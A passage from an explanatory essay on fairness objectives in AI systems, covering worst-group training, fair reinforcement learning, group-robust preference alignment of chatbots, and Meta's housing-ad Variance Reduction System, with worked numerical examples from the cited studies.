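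Another approach is to measure each group's regret, meaning how far its outcome falls short of the best the system could achieve for it. Under P, A's regret is 0 and B's is 6. Under Q they are 1 and 0, and under R they are 4 and 1. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret gives Q. Adding a constant to B's utilities doesn't change any of these regrets, so the two groups' scales don't need a common zero point, but they do need a common unit. If B's utilities were a tenth as large, P's maximum regret would be 0.6 and the rule would choose P.

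Regret has the same problem with irrelevant options. A fourth policy that gives A 16 and B −5 would have a maximum regret of 12, so the system wouldn't choose it, but adding it would raise the standard against which A's regret is measured. Q's maximum regret would then be 7 and P's would be 6, so the system would switch to P. Using regret also requires the moral assumption that people's complaints depend on what the system could have done for them and not on how badly off they are. I think few people would accept this once it is spelled out. If one group has 100 and could have had 110, while another has 1 and could have had 2, the first group has ten times the regret.

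Designers can instead compare something easier to observe than preferences, such as income, waiting times or missed cancers. Roberts describes a method that adjusts income for other circumstances. If Ann is ill and earns $40,000 but would be just as well off healthy on $25,000, her score is 25,000. These scores have a common unit and a zero. But someone has to choose good health as the benchmark and accept that two people with the same score are equally well off, even if one benefits far less from money.

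A panel could make these judgements, but its members will disagree about how A's gains compare with B's. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved that if their judgements compare only levels and differences, every method of merging them that meets a few mild conditions adopts one member's view. The panel can avoid this if members can also judge ratios, for example that A is three times as well off as B. It can then multiply the members' estimates, raising each to a power that reflects that member's influence. In his later review, Roberts doubts that people find such ratios as easy to understand as the statement that one person is better off than another.

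## Tests in classifiers and acting agents

Researchers who test fairness objectives usually set aside the problem of comparing welfare. They score every group with the same loss formula or the same kind of reward, treat equal scores as equally good, and examine how training affects the worst-off group.

### Worst-group training

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective of worst-group training, which minimises the highest group loss, as

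min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_g for the average loss in group g, and q_g for the weight on that group. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the weights move gradually, in a loop:

1. Calculate each group's average loss on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η is a small number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
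3. Adjust the model to lower the weighted sum of the group losses, then go back to step 1.

Suppose groups A and B start with a weight of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1, larger than a developer would normally choose. The weights become 0.35 and 0.65. B's weight keeps growing as long as B's loss is higher, even if B makes up only 1 per cent of the data.

In the example of the 100 people, if each group's loss is 10 minus its utility, the highest group loss is 9 under P, 3 under Q and 4 under R. Worst-group training therefore picks Q however small group B is, and there is no λ to set. But it is still maximin, so if B's cases are so noisy that no model could do well on them, B keeps nearly all the weight and A's loss can rise until it matches B's.

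The loop also needs the groups' training losses to differ. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this difference disappears in large neural networks. Zietlow and colleagues later had the same problem with penalties on the accuracy gap. Once every group's training loss is almost zero, step 2 multiplies each group's weight by about 1, so the weights stop changing even if the model does much worse on new examples from some groups.

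Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore stopped the network from fitting its training data so closely, by ending training early or penalising large parameters unusually strongly. The network then can't get every training example right, and the weights affect which groups' errors remain. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

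Designers can't count on gains of that size, since most of the image methods that Tan and colleagues compared didn't clearly beat well-tuned ordinary training. Panaganti and colleagues had more success, but they grouped maths problems rather than people. They sorted the problems by how often a language model currently solved them and gave more weight to groups with a high average loss. If they had used total loss, the most common kind of problem would have dominated, as group A does in a plain average. Across three model sizes, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct was 9 to 13 per cent higher than with standard training. This is an average over all problems, so it doesn't show how much the hardest group gained. People also usually can't leave group B, whereas a problem leaves the hard group once the model learns to solve it.

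### Groups that nobody listed

Worst-group training requires developers to know who belongs to which group, and they often don't. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto and colleagues, addresses this problem in systems that developers retrain repeatedly. Retraining can amplify a small drop in a group's share of users. Suppose group B starts as 15 of the 100 people, which is just enough for Q to have the higher average. If two of its members leave for unrelated reasons, B's share drops to 13.3 per cent and the system switches to P. This gives more of B's members a reason to leave, and P's lead grows as they do.

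The paper's approach uses only the losses. A simple version minimises the average loss of the worst-served 10 per cent of people. No group that makes up at least 10 per cent of the population can have a higher average loss than that, so minimising it protects every such group without anyone having to identify them. However, the worst-served 10 per cent may include many people whose records are wrong, and training then focuses on fitting those errors.

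Even when group labels are available, a penalty can miss unfairness where groups overlap. Suppose a lender's customers divide equally into northern men, northern women, southern men and southern women. The lender approves all the northern men and southern women, and nobody else. Men, women, northerners and southerners all have an approval rate of 50 per cent, so a penalty on the gap between men and women, or between north and south, is zero. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often met the requirements for each listed group but treated the overlaps between groups very unequally.

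Checking every intersection by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes define about 59,000 subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a known learning problem, predicting the classifier's decisions slightly better than chance. In the example, guessing "approved" for northern men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75 per cent of the time. The problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often solve it. Kearns and colleagues therefore alternate between a learner, which trains the classifier, and an auditor, which looks for the subgroup it treats most unfairly.

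The auditor can still miss a very small subgroup. If the lender approves half of all customers, knowing about a subgroup of 1 per cent improves the guesses by at most one percentage point, which is hard to tell from noise. The learner can also pass the audit by approving fewer people in the better-treated subgroups, so passing doesn't show that anyone gained.

Comparing group averages can also miss inequality within groups. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, mention a measure by Speicher and colleagues that applies economists' indices of income inequality to the benefits individuals get from an algorithm. Suppose a model gives 50 people in one group a benefit of 8 each and 50 in another 4 each, and a new model gives half of each group 9 and the other half 3. The gap between the group averages falls from 4 to 0 and the worse-off group's average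 rises from 4 to 6, so the new model does better under both a gap penalty and worst-group training. But the variance across all 100 people rises from 4 to 9, and 25 people in the poorer group drop from 4 to 3.

Heidari and colleagues also work with individuals, but they measure welfare instead of inequality. They apply a curve to each person's benefit, equivalent to an ε between 0 and 1, and minimise prediction error subject to a floor on the average of the results. In their example, one model gives five people 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Their welfare measure favours the unequal model. A measure of inequality alone favours the equal one, as would worst-group training with each person as a group, because the lowest benefit is 0.8 under the equal model and 0.78 under the other.

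In the experiments, raising the floor lowered accuracy but consistently narrowed the differences in error rates between social groups, even though the method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Because the floor applies to an average, it doesn't guarantee that the worst-off person gained.

### Training on everyone's returns

When a system acts over time, each stakeholder has a return, which is the total reward that stakeholder receives. Researchers train on fairness objectives much as Skalse and Abate suggest, by recalculating people's weights as training proceeds. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates everyone's expected return. A generalised Gini objective then sets the weights by rank. With a curved sum, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the weight

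1 / (ν + V)^α

where V is the person's expected return, ν is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and α is inequality aversion (ε). The algorithm also estimates each action's advantage for each person, meaning how much better it is for them than what the policy usually does. It adds up these advantages using the weights and makes actions with a positive sum more likely.

Suppose Ann's expected return is 10, Ben's is 1, ν is 0.1 and α is 1. Ann's weight is about 0.10 and Ben's is 0.91. An action that gives Ann 5 more and Ben 1 less has a weighted advantage of −0.41, so training makes the policy less likely to choose it, although it raises their combined return by 4.

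Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their method, no round of training lowers the objective. The policies settle where no single agent can raise the objective by changing its own behaviour, though several agents changing together might still raise it. They tested practical versions in two games where agents collect apples. In one, the apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them, and in the other, an agent has to clean a river before any apples grow. Compared with training on the total, their methods generally led to a lower Gini coefficient and agents collecting slightly more apples, though the advantage was minimal in the river game.

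Xu and colleagues don't give the worst-off agent's return, so these results don't show that it gained. The total can rise and the Gini coefficient can fall while the worst-off agent loses. For example, this happens if three agents go from 1, 5 and 12 apples to 0.9, 8.5 and 8.7.

Training also became unstable when α was above 1. At 1.5, an agent with a return of 0 gets over 30,000 times the weight of one with a return of 100, so the whole group's training depends on its worst learner. This is a problem for protecting very small groups, which requires a higher α.

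*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that a policy that is best under a generalised Gini objective also maximises some fixed weighted sum of returns. Developers can therefore train one network on many sets of weights and choose between the resulting policies later.

### Two games with neglected crops

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* does report returns for the worst-off stakeholder. In Four-Room, an agent collects three types of resource in a maze, and in Harvest-Regrow it collects four crops that grow back at different speeds. The types of resource stand in for stakeholders. The researchers trained three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, separately on total return and on a generalised Gini objective. They also adjusted the policy trained on total return after its training had finished. The table gives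 the total return, with the worst-off resource's return in brackets.

| Game and algorithm | Trained on the total | Trained on the Gini objective | Adjusted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, PPO | 290.0 (0.03) | 280.1 (57.05) | 296.5 (0.22) |
| Four-Room, A2C | 281.2 (0.18) | 257.2 (2.79) | 269.2 (0.33) |
| Four-Room, DQN | 286.4 (0.31) | 285.8 (0.24) | 287.4 (0.25) |
| Harvest-Regrow, PPO | 700.3 (0.01) | 483.1 (52.12) | 804.1 (0.03) |
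| Harvest-Regrow, A2C | 599.8 (0.01) | 613.5 (0.00) | 695.0 (0.02) |
| Harvest-Regrow, DQN | 529.9 (0.09) | 618.9 (0.05) | 638.9 (0.22) |

Agents trained to maximise the total almost completely neglected one resource in every case. With PPO, the Gini objective corrected this, and the worst-off resource gained a lot in absolute terms. But the total under this objective was 3 per cent lower in Four-Room and 31 per cent lower in Harvest-Regrow.

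With A2C and DQN, the same objective did little or nothing for the worst-off resource. A2C averaged 2.79 in Four-Room, but its results varied so much between runs that the average may come from one or two lucky ones. The algorithms probably failed because an agent has to harvest a neglected crop sometimes during training to learn that doing so raises the objective. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the Gini objective, because the researchers tuned the ordinary algorithms for these games but took the settings for Gini training from an earlier paper.

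To adjust a finished policy, the researchers train a second network to estimate how much each action will raise the Gini objective, given what each resource has received so far. The system then makes actions with higher estimates more likely. Suppose the weights are 2/3 for the worse off and 1/3 for the better off, and the running totals are 10 and 2. Another unit raises the objective by 0.67 if it goes to the resource with 2 and by 0.33 if it goes to the one with 10. Over a whole run, these increases add up to the objective's value for the final totals, so the objective is ex post, although the researchers argue for the ex ante version.

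This hardly helped the worst-off resource. In Four-Room with PPO, the paper's inequality measure fell from 0.87 to 0.64, mainly because the middle resource rose from about 27 to 88 and the top one fell. In Harvest-Regrow with PPO, the measure fell from 1.00 to 0.88, but the gap between the best-off and worst-off crops grew from about 700 to 723. The measure is relative, and gains for the two middle crops were enough to lower it. The second network learns mostly from the ordinary policy's behaviour, with some random actions mixed in, so its training data probably included too little of the neglected crop for it to learn that crop's value.

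The adjustment worked better in a third game, where the agent manages sea otters and the abalone they eat. There, both Gini training and the later adjustment raised the smaller of the two populations.

### Fining a principal for unequal wealth

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) tested an inequality penalty in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*. Two agents of different skill collect rewards, and a third player, the principal, offers both the same share of whatever they collect and keeps the rest. The agents can refuse the offer. All three learn by trial and error, and the principal's objective is its income minus λ times the variance of the three players' wealth.

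Suppose nobody has any wealth yet and the agents collect 6 and 3. Without the penalty, the principal would offer as little as the agents will accept. The variance is lowest when it offers 64 per cent, which leaves the agents with 3.9 and 1.9 and the principal with 3.2. At λ = 1, the principal's best offer is 54 per cent. No contract can make all three equally wealthy, because each agent gets the same percentage of what it collects.

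In the Coin Game, agents move around a grid picking up coins, and each earns more from coins of its own colour. In Gather-Trade-Build, they collect resources, trade them and build houses. The table compares the penalty with two alternatives, a principal that maximises only its own income and a fixed contract that gives the agents two thirds.

| Contract | Coin Game: total | Poorest player | Variance | Gather-Trade-Build: total | Poorest player | Variance |
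|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own income only | 3.4 | −0.2 | 4.7 | 134.5 | 17.7 | 736 |
| Fixed at two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 180.7 | 38.3 | 946 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 306.4 | 75.5 | 2,162 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 152.3 | 33.1 | 516 |

In the Coin Game, the penalty raised the poorest player from 11.2 to 14.7 without lowering the total. With a reward for the agents' total output, the poorest player got at most 6.9.

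However, the principal counts as one of the three players, and under the penalty it took roughly a third of the total. The poorer agent therefore had at most about 15.4, compared with 18.0 when the agents kept everything they collected. The penalty made the contract fairer among the three players but left the poorer agent worse off than with no principal.

In Gather-Trade-Build, setting λ to 1 cut the variance between players by almost half compared with the fixed contract, but the poorest player's wealth also fell, from 38.3 to 33.1. Setting λ to 0.1 nearly doubled the poorest player's wealth compared with the fixed contract, to 75.5, but produced the highest variance of any contract tested. A designer who judged the contracts by variance would have rejected the one that was best for the poorest player. The averages come from only five training runs, and the results at 0.1 varied a lot between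 runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The same λ is also a much heavier penalty in Gather-Trade-Build than in the Coin Game, because the players are several times richer. Doubling everyone's wealth doubles the principal's income but quadruples the variance.

Tłuczek and colleagues also prove that a principal that cares only about variance has no reason to offer contracts the agents will accept, because if the agents refuse to work, everyone has nothing and the variance is zero. Low variance can be misleading. In the Coin Game, the lowest variance in the experiment, 4.7, occurred under the principal that maximised its own income, because its contracts were so bad that the agents produced almost nothing.

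### Equality times productivity

Gather-Trade-Build comes from the AI Economist, a 2022 project in which Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to set taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. One of the project's objectives was equality times productivity. Tłuczek and colleagues calculate this as total wealth × (1 − Gini coefficient). This ranks outcomes the same way as the average minus a Gini penalty with λ = 1, so raising someone's wealth never lowers the score.

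Zheng and colleagues found that the learned taxes scored better on this product than standard tax formulas. The poorest workers may not have gained, because the product can rise even when they lose. In the Gather-Trade-Build contract experiments, rewarding the principal for the agents' output raised the product from 166.1 under the fixed contract to 168.2, but the poorest player's result fell from 38.3 to 31.5.

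### One policy for each group

All these methods produce a single policy for everyone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead train a few policies and assign each user to one of them. Users label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. The method provisionally divides the users into groups, fits a reward model to each group's labels, moves each user to the group whose model best predicts their labels, and repeats. It requires no other information about the users, so it can find groups that nobody specified in advance.

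The researchers tested this on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, who differed in how much they cared about qualities such as stability, speed and saving energy. With three or five policies and no inequality penalty, both the average user and the worst-off 30 per cent were more satisfied than with one policy trained on everyone's labels. Three or five policies also did better than fitting a separate reward model to each user, because 50 or 100 labels per person were too few.

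This works when people want different things and the system can give each of them what they want. It wouldn't help if P and Q were two ways of dividing a fixed budget, because group A could get its 10 only if group B got 1.

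## Tests in language models trained on human preferences

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group of a chatbot's users has to learn what that group wants, usually from annotators' choices. Standard practice is to fit one reward model to all the annotators' choices. Suppose members of group A pick the more technical of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and members of group B pick it 20 per cent of the time. If 90 members of A and 10 of B label equally often, the technical answer wins 74 per cent of the comparisons, and the fitted model scores it 1.05 higher than the other answer. Fitting to A alone would give a difference of 1.39, and fitting to B alone would give −1.39. The pooled model therefore slightly understates A's preference and ranks the two answers in the wrong order for B.

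### An impossibility theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that such errors are unavoidable when groups disagree. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on a reward model.) They showed that the pooled reward model's parameters differ from those that fit a particular group by at least

δ(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the annotators, D limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer, and δ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, δ is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.6 in the example. A chatbot trained on the pooled rewards therefore scores lower on the group's own reward model than one trained for that group alone.

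The proof assumes that annotators choose as the standard reward-model formula predicts and that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes unlimited data, so more data wouldn't help.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the pooled chatbot with one made for a single group. When groups want different answers, no single policy can serve every group as well as a chatbot made for that group alone, and this includes the policy produced by Chakraborty and colleagues' own method. The theorem doesn't establish which group should be served less well.

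### Training for whoever is worst served

Their answer is maximin. The method, also called MaxMin-RLHF, works like this:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each model to its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Score the chatbot's current answers with every group's model and find the group with the lowest average.
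4. Train the chatbot for one round on that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, and go back to step 3.

Step 3 treats the groups' rewards as comparable, which choices alone can't establish.

In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so the same review could satisfy both groups.

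The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, A and B, by following contrasting preference prompts. When the groups were the same size, a reward model trained on their pooled choices predicted 67 per cent of A's choices and 70 per cent of B's. When A was ten times larger, it predicted 72 per cent of A's choices and 42 per cent of B's, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A developer who tested the second model on the same ten-to-one mix would find an overall accuracy of about 69 per cent, roughly the same as with equal groups.

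Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots on three such pairs of preferences. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons the chatbots won.

| Pair and group | MaxMin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, A ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| First pair, B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
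| Second pair, A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Second pair, B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third pair, A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Third pair, B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin beats the lopsided pooled model by 10 to 15 points for B, with no loss for A. But the MaxMin reward models were trained on 30 users of each kind, so the pooled model with equal groups is the fairer comparison. Against that model, B gains 8 points in the first pair and only 2 or 3 in the others. With 50 prompts, one answer is worth 2 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

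### When the worst-off group is also rare

In practice, a minority supplies less data as well as fewer votes. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin treated the groups roughly equally only when the minority's share was at least about 20 per cent. As the share fell further below that level, the reviews suited the minority less.

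MaxMin fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons, and the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If group B supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound for B is ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Maximin training then puts heavy weight on a reward model that may be wrong about what B wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead describe every group's preferences as a mixture of the same few traits. The traits are learned from everyone's choices, so a group's own choices are only needed to determine its mixture. If 1,000 features describe an answer and there are ten traits, only ten numbers have to be estimated from B's data instead of 1,000. On film reviews, maths problems and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin. It should help less when B wants something that hardly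 anyone else cares about, because traits learned mostly from A's choices may not include it.

### Weighting groups inside the preference loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without separate reward models. They start from direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. For each comparison, the loss is

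−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where c is the answer the annotator chose, r is the one they rejected, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to an answer, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Ramesh and colleagues apply worst-group training to this, as researchers had done with classifiers, and raise the weights of high-loss groups as training proceeds. A group with 1 per cent of the data is sampled one time in a hundred, so the algorithm multiplies its loss by 100 to correct for size. In tests on global opinion data, this substantially improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences in loss between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also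 explore a compromise between the worst group's loss and the average.

The prompt names the annotator's group, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently. That makes the task much easier than finding one answer for everyone.

Low loss for a group also doesn't mean high welfare. The loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, and some groups are harder to predict. If A's members choose the same way 95 per cent of the time, the lowest possible average loss for them is 0.20. If B's members split evenly because they don't mind which answer they get, their average loss can't go below 0.69, and worst-group training would concentrate on them.

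A group's loss can fall while the model serves that group worse. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 10 per cent each, and training lowers these to 5 and 0.5 per cent. With β at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, but the group gets the answer it chose half as often. A model can also predict B's choices perfectly and still serve B badly if both answers in every comparison are poor ones for B.

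MaxMin has a similar weakness. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, the lowest reward goes to the group whose preferences, as represented by its reward model, are spread most evenly over the possible answers. A group that cares little or answers inconsistently may therefore look like the worst served.

### What pooling costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used four datasets of choices by real people. One, Community Alignment, contains judgements of chatbot answers by people in five countries. The others concern kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. The researchers estimated each person's preferences separately and calculated how different rules would affect everyone, without training a language model. They measured welfare as the improvement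 over a coin toss between the two options.

A pooled model that chooses with its fitted probabilities provably has the same average effects as a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each question and does what they would choose. The proof assumes that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. If people also always choose what they prefer, and each person is equally likely to label any question, everyone has the same chance of deciding. That lottery loses 26.0 per cent of the highest achievable average welfare on Community Alignment, 15.7 per cent for kidneys, 31.0 per cent for food donations and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems.

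These figures measure losses in average welfare, which are not the same as harm to minorities. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer one answer and everyone has the same amount at stake. Always giving that answer maximises average welfare. The lottery gives the other 20 people their answer a fifth of the time, which cuts the average gain over a coin toss by 40 per cent. Some of the loss therefore comes from giving minorities a say. In these datasets, the lottery spread welfare more evenly than the utilitarian optimum when choices were nearly deterministic. Unlike the lottery, a chatbot trained to maximise the pooled score gives the majority's answer nearly every time.

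On the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators did worse than a coin toss under both the lottery and the utilitarian optimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person. Average welfare fell further as they raised the minimum, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the decline.

### Choosing whom to ask

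Developers can also address inequality earlier, when they decide whose preferences to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses an AI model to guess most people's choices from their profiles and can collect real answers for only a fifth of the comparisons. A person's utility here is the accuracy of the labels that represent them, not welfare in the ordinary sense. The method selects whichever question would most increase a curved, weighted sum of these utilities.

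They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a subgroup with arbitrarily poor labels, even when the budget would allow perfect labels for that group and acceptable ones for everyone else. They also prove that if every group's minimum is achievable at once, some set of group weights has an optimal allocation that meets all the minimums. Fixed weights can't always enforce a minimum on a policy, as the example with three policies showed. They can here because each question improves only one person's labels and the developer can ask the most useful questions first, so further questions to the same group bring smaller and smaller gains.

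In tests on four collections of invented personas, the labels for the worst-represented 10 per cent scored 77 to 78 per cent without any real answers. Asking for answers at random raised this to about 82 per cent, and the new method with equal weights and no inequality aversion raised it to 87 or 88. Raising inequality aversion (ε) from 0 to 6 then added at most 0.3 points. One reason is that the researchers add 0.5 to every utility before applying the curve, so even when ε is 6, a person with a utility of 0.77 gets only about 2.2 times the weight of a person with 0.95.

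Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas had a much larger effect, raising label accuracy by 9 to 10 points for those personas and lowering it for the worst-represented ones. But once Ding and colleagues had trained a chatbot on the labels, four different settings of the weights and the curve changed each measure of its accuracy by no more than 0.13 points in two collections. Finding the labels that were probably wrong helped the worst-represented people far more than inequality aversion did.

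### Comparing a group with its own past

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, changed how training scores each answer. A common method samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The new method instead uses the average and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for users in the same preference group. If B's rewards have averaged 0.3 and A's 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.4 for B gets the same score as one with a reward of 0.9 for A.

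This stops training from neglecting people who are hard to please, but it doesn't favour the worse off, because subtracting each group's own average removes the information that B is at 0.3 and A at 0.8.

In one test, Wang and colleagues sorted users into clusters by their profiles and had a language model predict which film each person would watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.7 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points, so the worst-served cluster very probably gained. A rival method reached almost the same accuracy, 75.3 per cent, but with a gap of 23.2 points. When they assigned people to clusters at random, the improvement disappeared.

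### Who the groups were

Few of these groups resemble a minority that a real chatbot might neglect. In the MaxMin experiment, GPT-4 followed instructions, and sorting every simulated user correctly took only four rounds. Real people of the same age or nationality disagree with one another, and their choices overlap with those of other groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that pooling serves minorities badly, but acknowledges that its controlled data and fixed clusters limit how far the result generalises.

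Clusters such as Wang and colleagues' come from real behaviour, but people who suffer the same harm may be scattered across several of them, and protecting each cluster's average wouldn't protect those people. Demographic groups are easier to check, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that finer divisions leave fewer people in each group and so make estimates less reliable. They also show that a model can match the whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group choose an option, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50 per cent right.

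### A different answer for each user

Many of these conflicts disappear if the chatbot can give each user what they want. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to adapt to individual users. The starting model used in the drift penalty has learned mostly from the majority, so the method uses separate starting models for majority and minority users.

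Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show in *When to Ask a Question* that a system maximising average utility may not collect the information it needs to personalise its output. Suppose a chatbot writes emails with six features. Ninety users want the long, polite version of every feature and ten want the short, direct version. Each user gains one unit for every feature that suits them and loses one unit for answering a question. If the chatbot asks nothing and writes long, polite emails, each majority user gets 6 and each minority user gets 0, an average of 5.4. One question would reveal all of a user's preferences, but every user would then get 5, so a chatbot maximising the average doesn't ask. With more than ten features, asking would raise the average too.

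Some inequality aversion makes it better for the chatbot to ask questions, but Park and colleagues prove that with a lot of it, asking none can be best again. When preferences within each group vary, somebody may dislike every guess the chatbot makes and get 0, even if it asks no questions. If it asks one, more users get 0, because they only have to dislike the remaining guesses, whatever their answer to the question. Under maximin, the best option is then the one that leaves the fewest people at 0. In a test on 5,000 people's sushi preferences, where each question carried a smaller penalty, the best number of questions instead rose steadily, from four with no inequality aversion to all ten with a high level of it.

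A personalised answer can also harm people who never see the conversation. Someone may want a chatbot to write convincing lies, and Wang and colleagues warn that personalisation could help spread misinformation tailored to individual weaknesses. In other cases, everyone has to share one output, as in three of the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, even when annotators disagree about who should get it, so someone still has to decide how much each person's view counts.

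## What happened in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users or existing data, but outsiders have also examined two systems that affected real people. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) changed who saw housing ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Smart Check selected welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation. VRS is closer to an inequality penalty because it measures how unevenly an ad reaches different groups and changes the ad's bids to reduce the difference.

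### Measuring who sees a housing advertisement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for housing discrimination. It alleged that the algorithms used to select who sees a housing ad relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so the people who saw the ad could differ from the people the advertiser had targeted. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty, and to build a system to reduce the difference between the targeted and actual audiences.

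Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The first group, the eligible audience, is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more. The measure is

disparity = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

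with one term for each demographic group. The delivered share is the group's share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person. (The settlement calls this measure a variance, but it isn't the statistical variance.) *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Basileal Imana and colleagues, gives an example in which men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but men get 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6. The disparity is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and zip codes.

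This measure gives small groups little protection. Suppose group B has an eligible share of 10 per cent and none of its members see the ad. The disparity is again 0.1, so the ad would still meet a limit of 10 per cent. Under a limit of 5 per cent, the ad could still give B only half its share.

VRS works through the auction that Meta runs whenever it can show someone an ad. Each competing ad gets a score:

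bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose an ad with a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05 scores 0.25 and loses to a rival with 0.30. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the ad scores 0.35 and wins. While the ad is running, a trained model adjusts the bid up or down based on the latest disparity and a summary of the potential viewer that doesn't state their race or sex. This is closer to enforcing a floor with a moving multiplier than to applying a penalty with a fixed λ.

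The settlement required Meta to keep the disparity within 10 per cent for one set proportion of housing ads and within 5 per cent for another. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent.

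| Disparity | Target (% of ads) | Result (% of ads) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Race, within 10% | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Race, within 5% | 61.0 | 68.8 |

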